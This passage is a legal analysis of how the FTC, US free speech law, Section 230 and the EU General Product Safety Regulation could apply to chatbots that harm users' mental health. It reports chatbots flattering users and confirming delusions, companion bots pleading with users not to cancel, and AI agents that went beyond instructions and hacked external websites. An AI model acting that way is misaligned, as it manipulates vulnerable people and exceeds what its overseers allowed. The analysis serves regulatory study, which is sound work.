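| Suicide or self-harm | Yes, as physical injury |
| Psychosis or depression diagnosed by a doctor | Probably, as a health risk, and the cost of treatment is a financial loss |
| Sexualised contact with a minor | Probably, as a risk to the child's health and safety |
| Emotional dependence | Doubtful, unless it also cost the user money, work or health |
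| Ordinary anxiety, sadness or poor sleep | Probably not |

Suicide and self-harm fall outside the 1980 limit because the injury is not merely emotional, even though it came about through conversation. A few injuries can be enough. In the tractor case, one death and eleven burn injuries met the standard, although the company had sold more than a million tractors. A rare but serious failure in a widely used chatbot could also meet it.

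A diagnosed mental illness is a harder case, but it probably counts as substantial injury. The FTC wrote of risks to "health" without limiting the word to physical health. Its limit on subjective harm reflects the concern that a regulator cannot verify complaints such as how offended a television viewer felt. Two psychiatrists can check a diagnosis by examining the same patient and comparing their findings.

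The 1980 statement restricts the FTC most in cases of dependence. The agency could cite another footnote, which allows a small harm to many people to count as substantial. That reasoning works best for financial harm, as when a company takes two dollars from each of a million customers, and a court might not extend it to loneliness. The FTC would do better to look for a financial loss. If a companion chatbot pleads with a user not to cancel, and the user pays for another six months, the subscription fees are an ordinary consumer injury.

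### Avoidable harm and outweighed harm

A company will argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. This argument is reasonable for an adult who knows the risks, but much weaker for a child, or for someone who has come to believe what the chatbot tells them and no longer sees anything to avoid. In 1980 the FTC gave the example of sellers who promote fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients and, through undue influence, take away their ability to choose. People in a mental health crisis could fall into the same category.

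Users also have limited control over the feature that worries experts most. According to GAO, chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their views, and no universal setting turns this off. Users can reduce the tendency with custom settings or prompts, but only if they know about it. The companies can change the training and standing instructions for everyone. The FTC could argue that an injury is not reasonably avoidable if avoiding it requires a distressed person to reconfigure the software.

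The last condition, that the benefits do not outweigh the harm, would probably decide many cases. A general-purpose chatbot helps people write, study and work, and it comforts some of those who confide in it. If the FTC described the unfair practice as offering a chatbot that sometimes gives harmful answers, those benefits would almost certainly outweigh the harm. One of the FTC's criticisms of its own complaint against Rytr was that it had ignored the obvious benefits of AI.

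The FTC would need to define the practice narrowly. It might challenge a company whose chatbot continues a romantic role-play after a 14-year-old mentions suicide, or pleads with users who try to leave. The agency would then weigh the harm against the benefits of that feature alone, which may be few. It would also need evidence that the feature caused the harm or was likely to, which is easier to test when the practice is narrowly defined.

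### The NGL Labs case

The nearest precedent is a case about an anonymous messaging app. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney sued the app's maker, NGL Labs, and its two founders, who settled for $5 million and accepted a ban on offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. The FTC alleged that the company acted unfairly by marketing the app to children and teenagers when it knew that anonymous messaging exposed them to bullying. The complaint cited one consumer's report that a friend had attempted suicide because of the app.

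The case also involved deception. According to the complaint, NGL sent users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold them a subscription that would supposedly reveal the senders. NGL also claimed that AI filtered out bullying and other harmful messages, which the FTC alleged was false.

A companion chatbot would in some respects be an easier target than NGL, where other users wrote most of the cruel messages and the company's fault was to give them access to children. A chatbot's harmful words come from the company's own product. In the NGL case, the FTC also already treated serious psychological harm to young people as a possible basis for unfairness, despite the 1980 statement.

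But the NGL case settled, so no court tested the theory. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the case but wrote separately to limit its reach. He relied on the particular conduct alleged against NGL and did not read the complaint to mean that Section 5 forbids all marketing of anonymous messaging apps to teenagers. He also had constitutional concerns about a broader rule. Ferguson now chairs the agency, so his concurrence is probably a good guide to how it would treat chatbots. He might support a case against a company that marketed a companion chatbot to teenagers, knew that it encouraged self-harm and misled parents about its safeguards, but he would be unlikely to treat all companion chatbots for teenagers as unfair.

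### The 2025 study orders

The FTC's most direct work on psychological harm is the study of companion chatbots it began in September 2025. The FTC asked the seven companies how they test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and enforce age limits. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks.

The questions about engagement and characters could be especially useful. If a company had found that its most attached users were also its most distressed, but kept rewarding the model for longer conversations, its answers might show that it knew about the harm and had a reason to tolerate it. But the study mainly concerns children and teenagers, not adults who become delusional after weeks with a general-purpose chatbot. Luka, Replika's maker, did not receive an order.

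In March 2026, Mufarrige said the study was continuing and should increase transparency "without depressing innovation in AI". As of early December 2026, the FTC had not published a report on it. This is not unusual, since the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. On the same timetable, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029 and describe models that had been out of use for years.

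### The 2026 investigation

A separate FTC investigation could lead to enforcement, but it seems to concern dangers other than psychological harm. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and confirmed it on 30 September. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) linked it to the companies' disclosures that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked external websites.

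On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received such demands too, though the FTC did not name them.

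None of these accounts mentions mental health, suicide or emotional dependence. The investigation appears to be about something else, but its requests for documents on safeguards and marketing are broad enough to cover a company's tests of how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. The FTC could build a deception case on those tests if the company's public claims differed from the results.

### The proposed policy on steering AI outputs

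The FTC has also proposed a theory of deception that might discourage companies from making their models safer. It announced its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. Inside Privacy (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws lead developers to alter a model's outputs.

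Under the FTC's deception theory, as summarised by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), AI companies market their products, expressly or by implication, as tools that give the best answer they can. A company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users breaks that promise and may deceive them. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) aimed the theory at companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a state law that pushes them to do so.

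Changes made for users' mental health are not an obvious target, but the wording of the theory is broader than its examples. How much it threatens them depends on the change:

- Training a model not to confirm delusions moves its answers towards the truth. A company that stops its chatbot from agreeing that the neighbours are spies has made it more accurate, so the proposal gives no reason to object.
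- Refusing to state a lethal dose withholds a correct answer. The company could reply that reasonable consumers expect such refusals, and that a refusal misleads nobody about the dose.
- Softening an answer is the hardest case. Suppose a model tells a distressed user that their illness is "often manageable" when the survival figures are poor. If the company trained it to do this and told nobody, the FTC's theory could apply.

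Disclosure would remove most of the risk of deception. The FTC accepts in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. According to Techdirt, the disclosure would have to be clear and conspicuous. A company could tell users at the start of a conversation that the chatbot will not discuss methods of self-harm and may direct them to a crisis line. A safety policy on a page that few users visit might not be enough.

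ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), another law firm's critique, argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This objection is especially strong for emotional support. When someone asks whether they are a failure, there is no correct answer for a company to steer the model away from. Whether the model encourages them or questions the premise, its reply reflects choices the developer made in training.

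The theory could also be used against a company that trains its chatbot to agree with users because agreement keeps them talking. Such a company has steered the chatbot towards an objective that most users don't know about. If it also advertises the chatbot as honest and reliable, the FTC's reasoning applies at least as well as it does to political bias. The agency's announcement does not mention this use, but a future Commission could adopt it.

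State safeguards could also face a problem because the FTC argues that federal law displaces conflicting state laws. A company might cite that argument against a state requirement to interrupt a conversation about suicide. The argument would be weak, since directing someone to a crisis line makes no false claim. A policy statement also explains how the FTC reads the law and does not bind courts. No final version of the statement is public as of early December 2026.

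### What the FTC can order

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to change its conduct, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The order typically lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000. For a chatbot company, an order might ban claims that the chatbot is a therapist, require evidence for health claims, bar children from using the product or require independent tests of its crisis responses. Anthropic has warned that the current investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Curi.

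If a company refuses to settle, the FTC's order has to be specific. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an order requiring the laboratory company LabMD to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe for vulnerable users" could fail for the same reason. An order to end sexual role-play with minors' accounts would be much easier to enforce.

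The FTC has less power to obtain money. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally pays no civil penalty, unless the FTC had formally notified it about practices condemned in earlier litigated cases. For about forty years, the agency got refunds for most fraud victims by asking courts to order them under Section 13(b) of the Act. In 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not authorise such payments. In its 2026 testimony, the agency asked Congress to restore the power. It can still seek money through another route, but usually only after winning an administrative case, and only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent.

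Other statutes fill some of the gap. Mufarrige listed a $10 million penalty against Disney under the children's privacy law and a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over subscriptions. The FTC can also sue jointly with a state whose law provides for refunds and penalties. Under these routes, the amount a company owes depends on the type of violation, not the seriousness of the injury, so a company that hid the price of a companion chatbot's monthly plan could owe far more than one that disclosed the price but whose chatbot made a user psychotic.

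A rule for all chatbot companies would let the FTC seek penalties for first violations, but it would take years. The agency must show that the practice is widespread, analyse costs and benefits, and give opponents a chance to be heard. For example, the FTC began updating a rule on subscriptions in 2019 and finished in 2024, but an appeals court struck the update down in 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC began asking for comments again in March 2026. Mufarrige supports only narrow rules that rest on strong empirical evidence and address a clearly defined market failure, and evidence on how often chatbots make people ill is still disputed.

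The FTC does not review products before they are released. It can ask a court to stop a company that is breaking the law or about to break it, but it may first learn of a problem from a news report or from the family of someone who has died.

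## How US free speech law limits regulation of what a chatbot says

The FDA, the CPSC and the FTC would all face a First Amendment objection if they tried to regulate a chatbot that harms people through conversation, because the hazard is the chatbot's words and the amendment restricts government control of speech. If an agency ordered a company to stop its companion chatbot from telling users that their families don't understand them, the company would say that the government was editing its work.

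An agency's chance of defending such an order depends on how a court classifies it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a rule that targets speech because of its subject or message. The government must then prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can. Fraud and defamation are among the few long-standing exceptions to strict scrutiny. Courts are even harsher on viewpoint discrimination, where a law allows one opinion on a subject and forbids the opposite one. They are more lenient towards rules on conduct that affect speech only incidentally, and towards rules that make businesses disclose plain facts. An agency would avoid all of these tests if it could show that a chatbot's output is not speech.

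### The case for protection

Chatbot companies rely heavily on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. A companion chatbot that plays a character has several of these features.

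*Brown* also shows how much evidence strict scrutiny requires. California cited psychological studies linking violent games to aggression in children, but the Court found that they showed correlation at best and that the effects were small. An agency that wanted to control what a chatbot says would need better evidence.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court said that platforms make protected editorial choices when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. Techdirt, criticising the FTC's proposed policy on steering AI outputs, argues that developers make the same kind of choice when they decide how a model should answer. This argument is stronger for a model trained to follow written principles than for one trained to say whatever users rate highly, because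 the *Moody* majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still expressing a human choice.

Users also have a right to receive information, even if the company itself is not expressing anything. A person who asks ChatGPT about abortion, for example, has an interest in getting an uncensored answer, even if a machine wrote it. This is probably the best argument for protecting chatbot output because it does not require anyone to have meant the words. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that, without protection, a government could allow chatbots to recognise only two genders. The free speech group FIRE raised a similar concern in its *Proposed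 Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what it may contain.

### The case against protection

Opponents reply that a chatbot's output may express nobody's view. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She argued that output is speech only if it reflects a person's intent to communicate a message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. No Character.AI employee wrote or approved the messages her son received. A company that tells users to treat everything its characters say as fiction would also struggle to claim a particular reply as its own opinion, although novelists also present their characters' words as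 fiction.

The court in Garcia relied partly on a 1983 appeal about Blackie, a cat whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat. The appeals court said Blackie was not a "person" and so had no rights under the Bill of Rights. A chatbot has none either, but that does not settle what rights its developer or users have.

Another argument is that many of the features regulators worry about are conduct rather than speech. A rule that stopped companion apps from sending children notifications at night to draw them back into a conversation would apply regardless of the notifications' content. A limit on how long a chatbot stores what a child confides would also apply to every subject, although the company could object that memory affects what the chatbot says next.

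Age checks are harder to classify because they control who may receive speech. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, but *Brown* protects minors' access to much other material. An age check for sexual role-play is therefore easier to defend than one for every conversation with a chatbot.

### The Garcia ruling

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida became one of the first courts to consider these arguments, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

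Conway held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and at this stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, but in her view they had not explained which similarities mattered or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

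Conway did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech, so Character Technologies could have tried again with a fuller argument and more evidence. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling "misses the mark", and FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory. The second criticism is a little unfair, since Conway's main complaint was that the defendants had given her so little to analyse.

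Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's conclusion that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Her ruling does not bring the app within the CPSC's remit, but it suggests that an agency might describe a hazard as, for example, a missing age check or a failure to interrupt a crisis, rather than as an objectionable opinion.

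Her distinction is hard to apply when the design consists of words. Garcia alleged that characters displayed a fake typing indicator, wrote "uhm" to seem nervous, and often insisted that they were real people. The typing indicator is easy to call a design feature. "I am real" is also a design feature if the company trained its characters to say it, but a rule against saying it would control the content of speech.

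No appeals court will review the ruling in that case. A defendant cannot automatically appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Character.AI and Google settled this one and four related suits in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*. Other judges may follow Conway's decision, but they do not have to.

The argument has continued in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, in which a widow alleges that the chatbot helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, Law360's *Widow Says Free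 Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported.

### What Chiles v. Salazar means for therapy chatbots

The most important recent decision for therapy chatbots is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about a human counsellor. On 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, who had challenged a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors. The law forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Although Chiles only talked with her clients, the lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under a lenient test.

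The Court held that talk therapy is speech, even if a state calls it "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality", and that a professional licence does not reduce the speech's protection. Because Colorado allowed one view and banned the other, the law discriminated by viewpoint, and the Court sent the case back for much stricter review. It also rejected the idea that the prevailing standard of care limits what a professional may say. *This is Not Medical Advice*, a commentary by the health law centre CHLPI, concludes that the decision places a particularly high burden on states that want to restrict talk therapies outside the medical consensus.

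This could make it harder for the FDA to regulate therapy chatbots. The FDA requires behavioural therapy devices to deliver a validated therapy, and for a chatbot that is close to a requirement about what it says. Courts could also see premarket review as a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which they particularly distrust. Colorado argued that it was regulating only treatment and lost, so the FDA could not rely on that argument alone.

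The FDA would still have a better case than Colorado. It requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for any therapy, whatever opinions the therapy involves. The requirement also applies only if the maker chooses to sell a product for a disease, so the same company could offer the same conversation without medical claims. The Court noted that Chiles used no medical devices, but that doesn't help the FDA much if a device only talks. *Chiles* also does not settle whether a chatbot's replies are speech, because Chiles was a person with views of her own.

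Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law regulating the content of therapy without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She thought courts might not need to apply the strictest review to such laws when they govern speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices. A requirement that every therapy chatbot test for suicide risk could be one of these laws. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the majority had made therapies consisting only of speech "effectively unregulatable". She probably overstated the effect of a decision about viewpoint discrimination, but the majority did not say how it would treat a viewpoint-neutral rule.

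The viewpoint test can be awkward to apply to a ban on encouraging suicide. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should be free to encourage suicide, but a rule that forbids encouraging it and allows discouraging it treats two sides of a subject differently. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, which can cover speech that enables a particular person's suicide.

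The majority in *Chiles* also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. It said that this demanding standard may leave enough room for protected speech, whereas Colorado could punish counsellors simply for expressing a view. By the same reasoning, an agency's action would be easier to defend if the agency first proved that a chatbot had injured people than if it fined a company because the chatbot said something forbidden.

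### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words

Companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". People generally cannot sue Facebook for defamation over a user's post because of this law. A company can raise the same defence in a civil case brought by the FTC.

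Section 230 fits chatbots badly because the company's own software composes the replies. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found no court that had explicitly extended the section to generative AI. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote it in Congress, has said that it "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not use the defence in Garcia's case, although no court had definitively settled whether it applies to chatbots.

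The closest ruling of 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. Investors said they had lost money to a penny-stock fraud whose advertisements Meta's generative AI had helped to write. In March, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had supplied the inspiration but the new language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the scammers' advertisements. Goldman (2026) notes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 would not cover newly generated text but might still cover text that a model copies word for word. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* before trial, in June, on securities law grounds.

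If other courts follow *Bouck*, Section 230 will not protect most of what a chatbot says. A Character.AI user may write a therapist character's name and description, but the model writes the character's replies. The company would have a better defence for the description, and perhaps for recommending the character to a teenager. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Reason suggests that a court could treat the chatbot as the other "provider" of the content. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would protect the company from liability for words that nobody else could answer for.

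### Which measures are safest

Regulators have the strongest legal basis when they act against false claims, because fraud is a long-standing exception to free speech protection and the government may ban misleading advertising. If a company advertises an untested chatbot as a proven treatment, the FTC can challenge the advertising without deciding what the chatbot may say. If a chatbot character gives out a fake licence number, the agency should tie that false claim to the sale of the service, because the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected.

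Required disclosures are fairly safe from free speech challenges if they are factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI, not a licensed therapist" should qualify, but "This product causes depression" probably would not while researchers still dispute it. An agency can't assume that every health notice will survive a challenge, because in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy clinics give clients messages chosen by the state.

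Requiring incident reports carries little First Amendment risk if an agency asks for facts, such as how many users a company knows to have attempted suicide after long conversations. Such a requirement doesn't restrict what the chatbot says. A company could much more easily challenge a demand that it justify its policy on discussing religion or gender with distressed users.

Some design rules depend on what a chatbot says, and others do not. In *Chiles*, the Court gave the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which a city may enforce against someone burning a flag because the ban applies whatever the message. A rule requiring a daily time limit for children's accounts or a working cancel button resembles that ban. A rule against training a chatbot to be too agreeable does not, because an inspector would have to read the replies and decide where the chatbot should have disagreed.

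Rules that directly control what a chatbot says are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. An agency that prohibited chatbots from criticising psychiatric medication would almost certainly lose in court, even if the criticism had led some patients to stop taking their medication. A rule against giving a suicidal user instructions for a suicide method would have a much better chance of being upheld, because most states already make it a crime to assist a suicide.

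## How the EU's general product safety law covers chatbots and mental health

The CPSC's current leadership says that an injury means a physical injury, but the EU's nearest equivalent to the CPSC's statute, the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), uses a broader concept of health. The GPSR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied in all member states since 13 December 2024. It bans businesses from selling unsafe consumer products of almost any type, and it covers risks that more specific EU laws leave out. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, coordinates them.

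In the EU regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, legislators quoted the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. They also wrote that a safety assessment should consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties. The articles refer only to "health and safety". Whether that includes mental health is a matter of interpretation, but the recitals make it hard to argue that it doesn't.

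### What counts as a product

The GPSR defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies to consumers, whether or not they pay for it, "including in the context of providing a service". An item qualifies if its maker intends it for consumers, or if consumers are likely to use it under reasonably foreseeable conditions. A free chatbot can therefore be a product if the company supplies it commercially and directs its business at people in the EU.

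Foreseeable use also matters when an authority judges whether the product is safe. This differs sharply from American device law, under which the FDA looks at the use the maker intends. The GPSR requires the maker to allow for how people will predictably use the product as well. A company could hardly argue that it did not foresee lonely users confiding in its general-purpose chatbot, even if it says the chatbot is not meant for emotional support.

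The regulation excludes medicines, food, antiques and a few other categories, but not software. Where another EU law with the same objective covers a risk, that law applies instead. If a therapy chatbot is a medical device, for example, the GPSR covers only the risks that medical device law does not.

### Whether software is an "item"

The definition of a product does not mention software. According to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the consensus used to be that software counted only as a component of a physical product. The European Commission rejected that view in writing in November 2024. Its *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that "any item" in the definition is broad enough to include standalone software, although the GPSR regulates only the safety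 of software.

Cooley's *European Commission* (2024) called this a controversial position. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, finds it questionable to include pure software, given how the law came about. During the GPSR negotiations, the technology policy site Project DISCO reported that some lawmakers wanted to extend the regulation to intangible items, whether or not these interacted with a physical product. The final definition contains no such wording, although legislators did use the word "software" elsewhere in the regulation, for instance to define an online interface.

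But the text also supports the Commission. Under Article 6, assessors must consider how "other products" might affect the one they are assessing, including "non-embedded items" that determine or change how it works. The most obvious example of such an item is an app that controls a device. If an app is an "item" and one of the "other products" in Article 6, it is hard to see why it would not also be an item in the definition.

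### The guidelines of November 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), a handbook for businesses published on 21 November 2025, include "apps and software products, including for example chatbots" in the definition of a product. The guidelines are also more specific about mental health than the regulation is. They state that a product's design and foreseen use should not create risks for people's cognitive abilities or "cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep quality".

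The European Commission lists poor sleep alongside depression. In the US, poor sleep would probably not count as a substantial injury under the FTC's unfairness test, and Feldman's reading of the CPSC's statute excludes it altogether. The Commission does not say how much lost sleep is too much, and on a literal reading even an e-book app would be unsafe if a good novel kept the reader awake. The general definition of a safe product supplies the limit, since it allows small risks compatible with the product's use.

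The guidelines have little legal force. They state that only the legislation is binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission also reserves the right to take a different position in court. A national authority can still cite the guidelines to explain why it is investigating a chatbot, and a company that ignored them would have trouble claiming it had no warning. But the authority would have to base any order on the regulation.

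### Product or service

The Commission's position is weakest for chatbots that run on their maker's servers, because the GPSR does not cover services. For example, it does not apply to advice that a therapist gives by video. Someone who takes the same worries to ChatGPT never receives a copy of the model. At most, they have a small app that sends their words to the company's computers and displays the reply. If the app alone is the product, the GPSR might cover an app that overheats a phone but not a reply that encourages a delusion.

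But the GPSR also covers products that people use in the course of a service. The Commission's examples are a rented bicycle, an exercise machine in a gym and the ink in a tattoo studio. A hosted chatbot is most like the exercise machine. In both cases, the company owns the product and keeps it on its premises, but the customer operates it and may be hurt by it. On this view, the GPSR covers the chatbot even though the company also provides a service by running the servers.

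A company could reply that an exercise machine can be separated from the gym, while a chatbot's user gets only the conversation. It could add that banks, search engines and film streaming sites also let customers operate software on a remote computer. If all of these were products, the law's exclusion of services would cover very little online.

The company can draw some support from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a summary of the Commission's advice on that law, reports that standalone software delivered from the cloud is not by itself a "product with digital elements". The Act has its own definition of that phrase, so the advice does not settle what "any item" means in the GPSR, but it shows that the Commission can distinguish cloud software from products when a law requires it.

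The Commission probably has the better argument, because legislators included "in the context of providing a service" in the definition and aimed for a high level of consumer protection. A companion app downloaded from an app store would make the best test case, and a chatbot in a web browser would make the worst. It would be odd if the law treated the two differently when the same model writes the same replies, but until the Court of Justice decides, a company can seriously argue that its hosted chatbot is a service.

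### What makes a chatbot safe

Under the general safety requirement in Article 5, businesses may place or make available on the market only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, provided these are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Any other product is "dangerous".

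Article 6 lists what an assessment must consider. Most of the list transfers to chatbots fairly easily:

- The product's design and technical features, which for a chatbot would include its tendency to agree, its memory of earlier conversations and the notifications that draw users back.
- Its presentation, including age labels, warnings and instructions.
- The people who use it, with particular attention to vulnerable consumers such as children, older people and people with disabilities.
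- Its appeal to children, even if the maker did not design it for them. A companion with a cartoon face could raise this problem whatever age the terms of service specify.
- Its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", where the nature of the product requires it.

Taylor Wessing reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring continuous assessment of products that learn, even low-risk ones, because new hazards may appear after sale. That requirement suits a companion chatbot that adapts to one user over several months. The definition of a safe product also refers to "actual duration of use", which may help cover harm from long conversations. If people talk to a chatbot for six hours, and its safety filter works for ten minutes but fails by then, the chatbot is not obviously safe.

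When deciding whether a chatbot is dangerous, an authority may consider the state of the art, the opinion of scientific bodies and what consumers can reasonably expect. It cannot call a chatbot dangerous merely because a rival chatbot is safer or because the maker could have made it safer. A competitor's better crisis response could therefore be evidence of what is technically possible, but it would not be enough on its own to show that a chatbot is dangerous.

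A maker can gain a presumption of safety by following a European standard that the Commission has recognised for the GPSR. The presumption covers only the risks that the standard addresses, so a standard on how chatbots should respond to suicidal messages would not protect a maker in a case about dependence. An authority can also override the presumption if it has evidence that the product is dangerous.

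### The maker's risk analysis and accident reports

Under the GPSR, the manufacturer must analyse a product's risks and draw up a technical file before putting it on sale, but no authority has to approve the product first. The file describes the product and, where appropriate, each possible risk and what the manufacturer did to remove or reduce it. The manufacturer must keep the file up to date, store it for ten years and give it to an authority on request.

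The Commission's template for this file has spaces for a photograph of the packaging and for the product's material and composition. A chatbot company would have to leave those blank and focus on the section on risks. A reasonable entry there might describe how the model could reinforce a delusion, report results from tests with long simulated conversations, and explain what the company changed. The Commission expects the file to cover every risk the company has identified, however small.

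The documentation rule could be the easiest one for an authority to enforce. To order a recall, the authority would have to establish that the chatbot is dangerous, whereas to show a breach of this rule, it might only have to request the file and find that the company never considered mental health. That would not prove that anyone had been harmed, but the company would then have to assess the risk.

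The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name or trademark. A start-up that licenses a language model and sells it as a companion named Luna is therefore the manufacturer of Luna, even though it did not train the model. A manufacturer outside the EU needs a responsible person in the EU. A software update may require a new risk assessment if it substantially changes the product and affects its safety, so a company that replaces the model behind a companion may need to reassess the risks.

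After launch, the company must provide a channel for complaints, investigate them and keep a register. If it has reason to believe the product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities through an online portal called the Safety Business Gateway.

Article 20 of the GPSR adds a duty to report accidents "without undue delay". An accident is an occurrence in which use of a product resulted in death or in serious adverse effects on someone's health, permanent or temporary, including illnesses. A serious illness therefore counts even if the person recovers, whereas a psychotic episode might escape reporting under the FDA's device rules because the patient recovered. A few weeks of poor sleep would probably not be serious enough, even though the Commission counts poor sleep as a health risk.

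The company must first check whether the product may have caused the accident. The Commission wants the report as soon as there is "possible causality", even if the company has not finished a risk assessment. For a chatbot, the transcript would often be enough to show a possible connection. If a user went to hospital believing that his neighbours were spies, and the chatbot had agreed with him for three weeks, the company would have to report the case even if his doctors thought he might have become ill anyway.

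### The precautionary principle and the burden of evidence

Article 2 requires everyone who applies the GPSR to take "due account of the precautionary principle". According to the Commission's FAQ, the principle allows action when scientific evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, but a preliminary and objective scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. National authorities could already rely on the principle under the directive that the GPSR replaced. Businesses must now apply it too, for instance when they analyse risks or decide how to reduce them.

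This means an authority needs less evidence, but it still needs some. If several studies found that heavy users of companion chatbots were more depressed than light users, but did not show what caused the difference, a European authority could treat that as grounds for concern, especially if a short experiment pointed the same way. Correlational evidence of this kind did not satisfy the US Supreme Court in *Brown*. The authority could not rely on a few alarming newspaper stories, because those are not a scientific evaluation.

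The guidelines set a slightly lower threshold than the FAQ, requiring only "reason to doubt the safety" of a product's effect on health. An authority would be wise to use the FAQ's stricter threshold, because a company that challenged an order would ask to see the scientific evaluation behind it. The principle also does not specify which measure to choose. Uncertain evidence could more easily justify a warning, or a limit on late-night notifications to teenagers, than a ban on a product that many adults find comforting.

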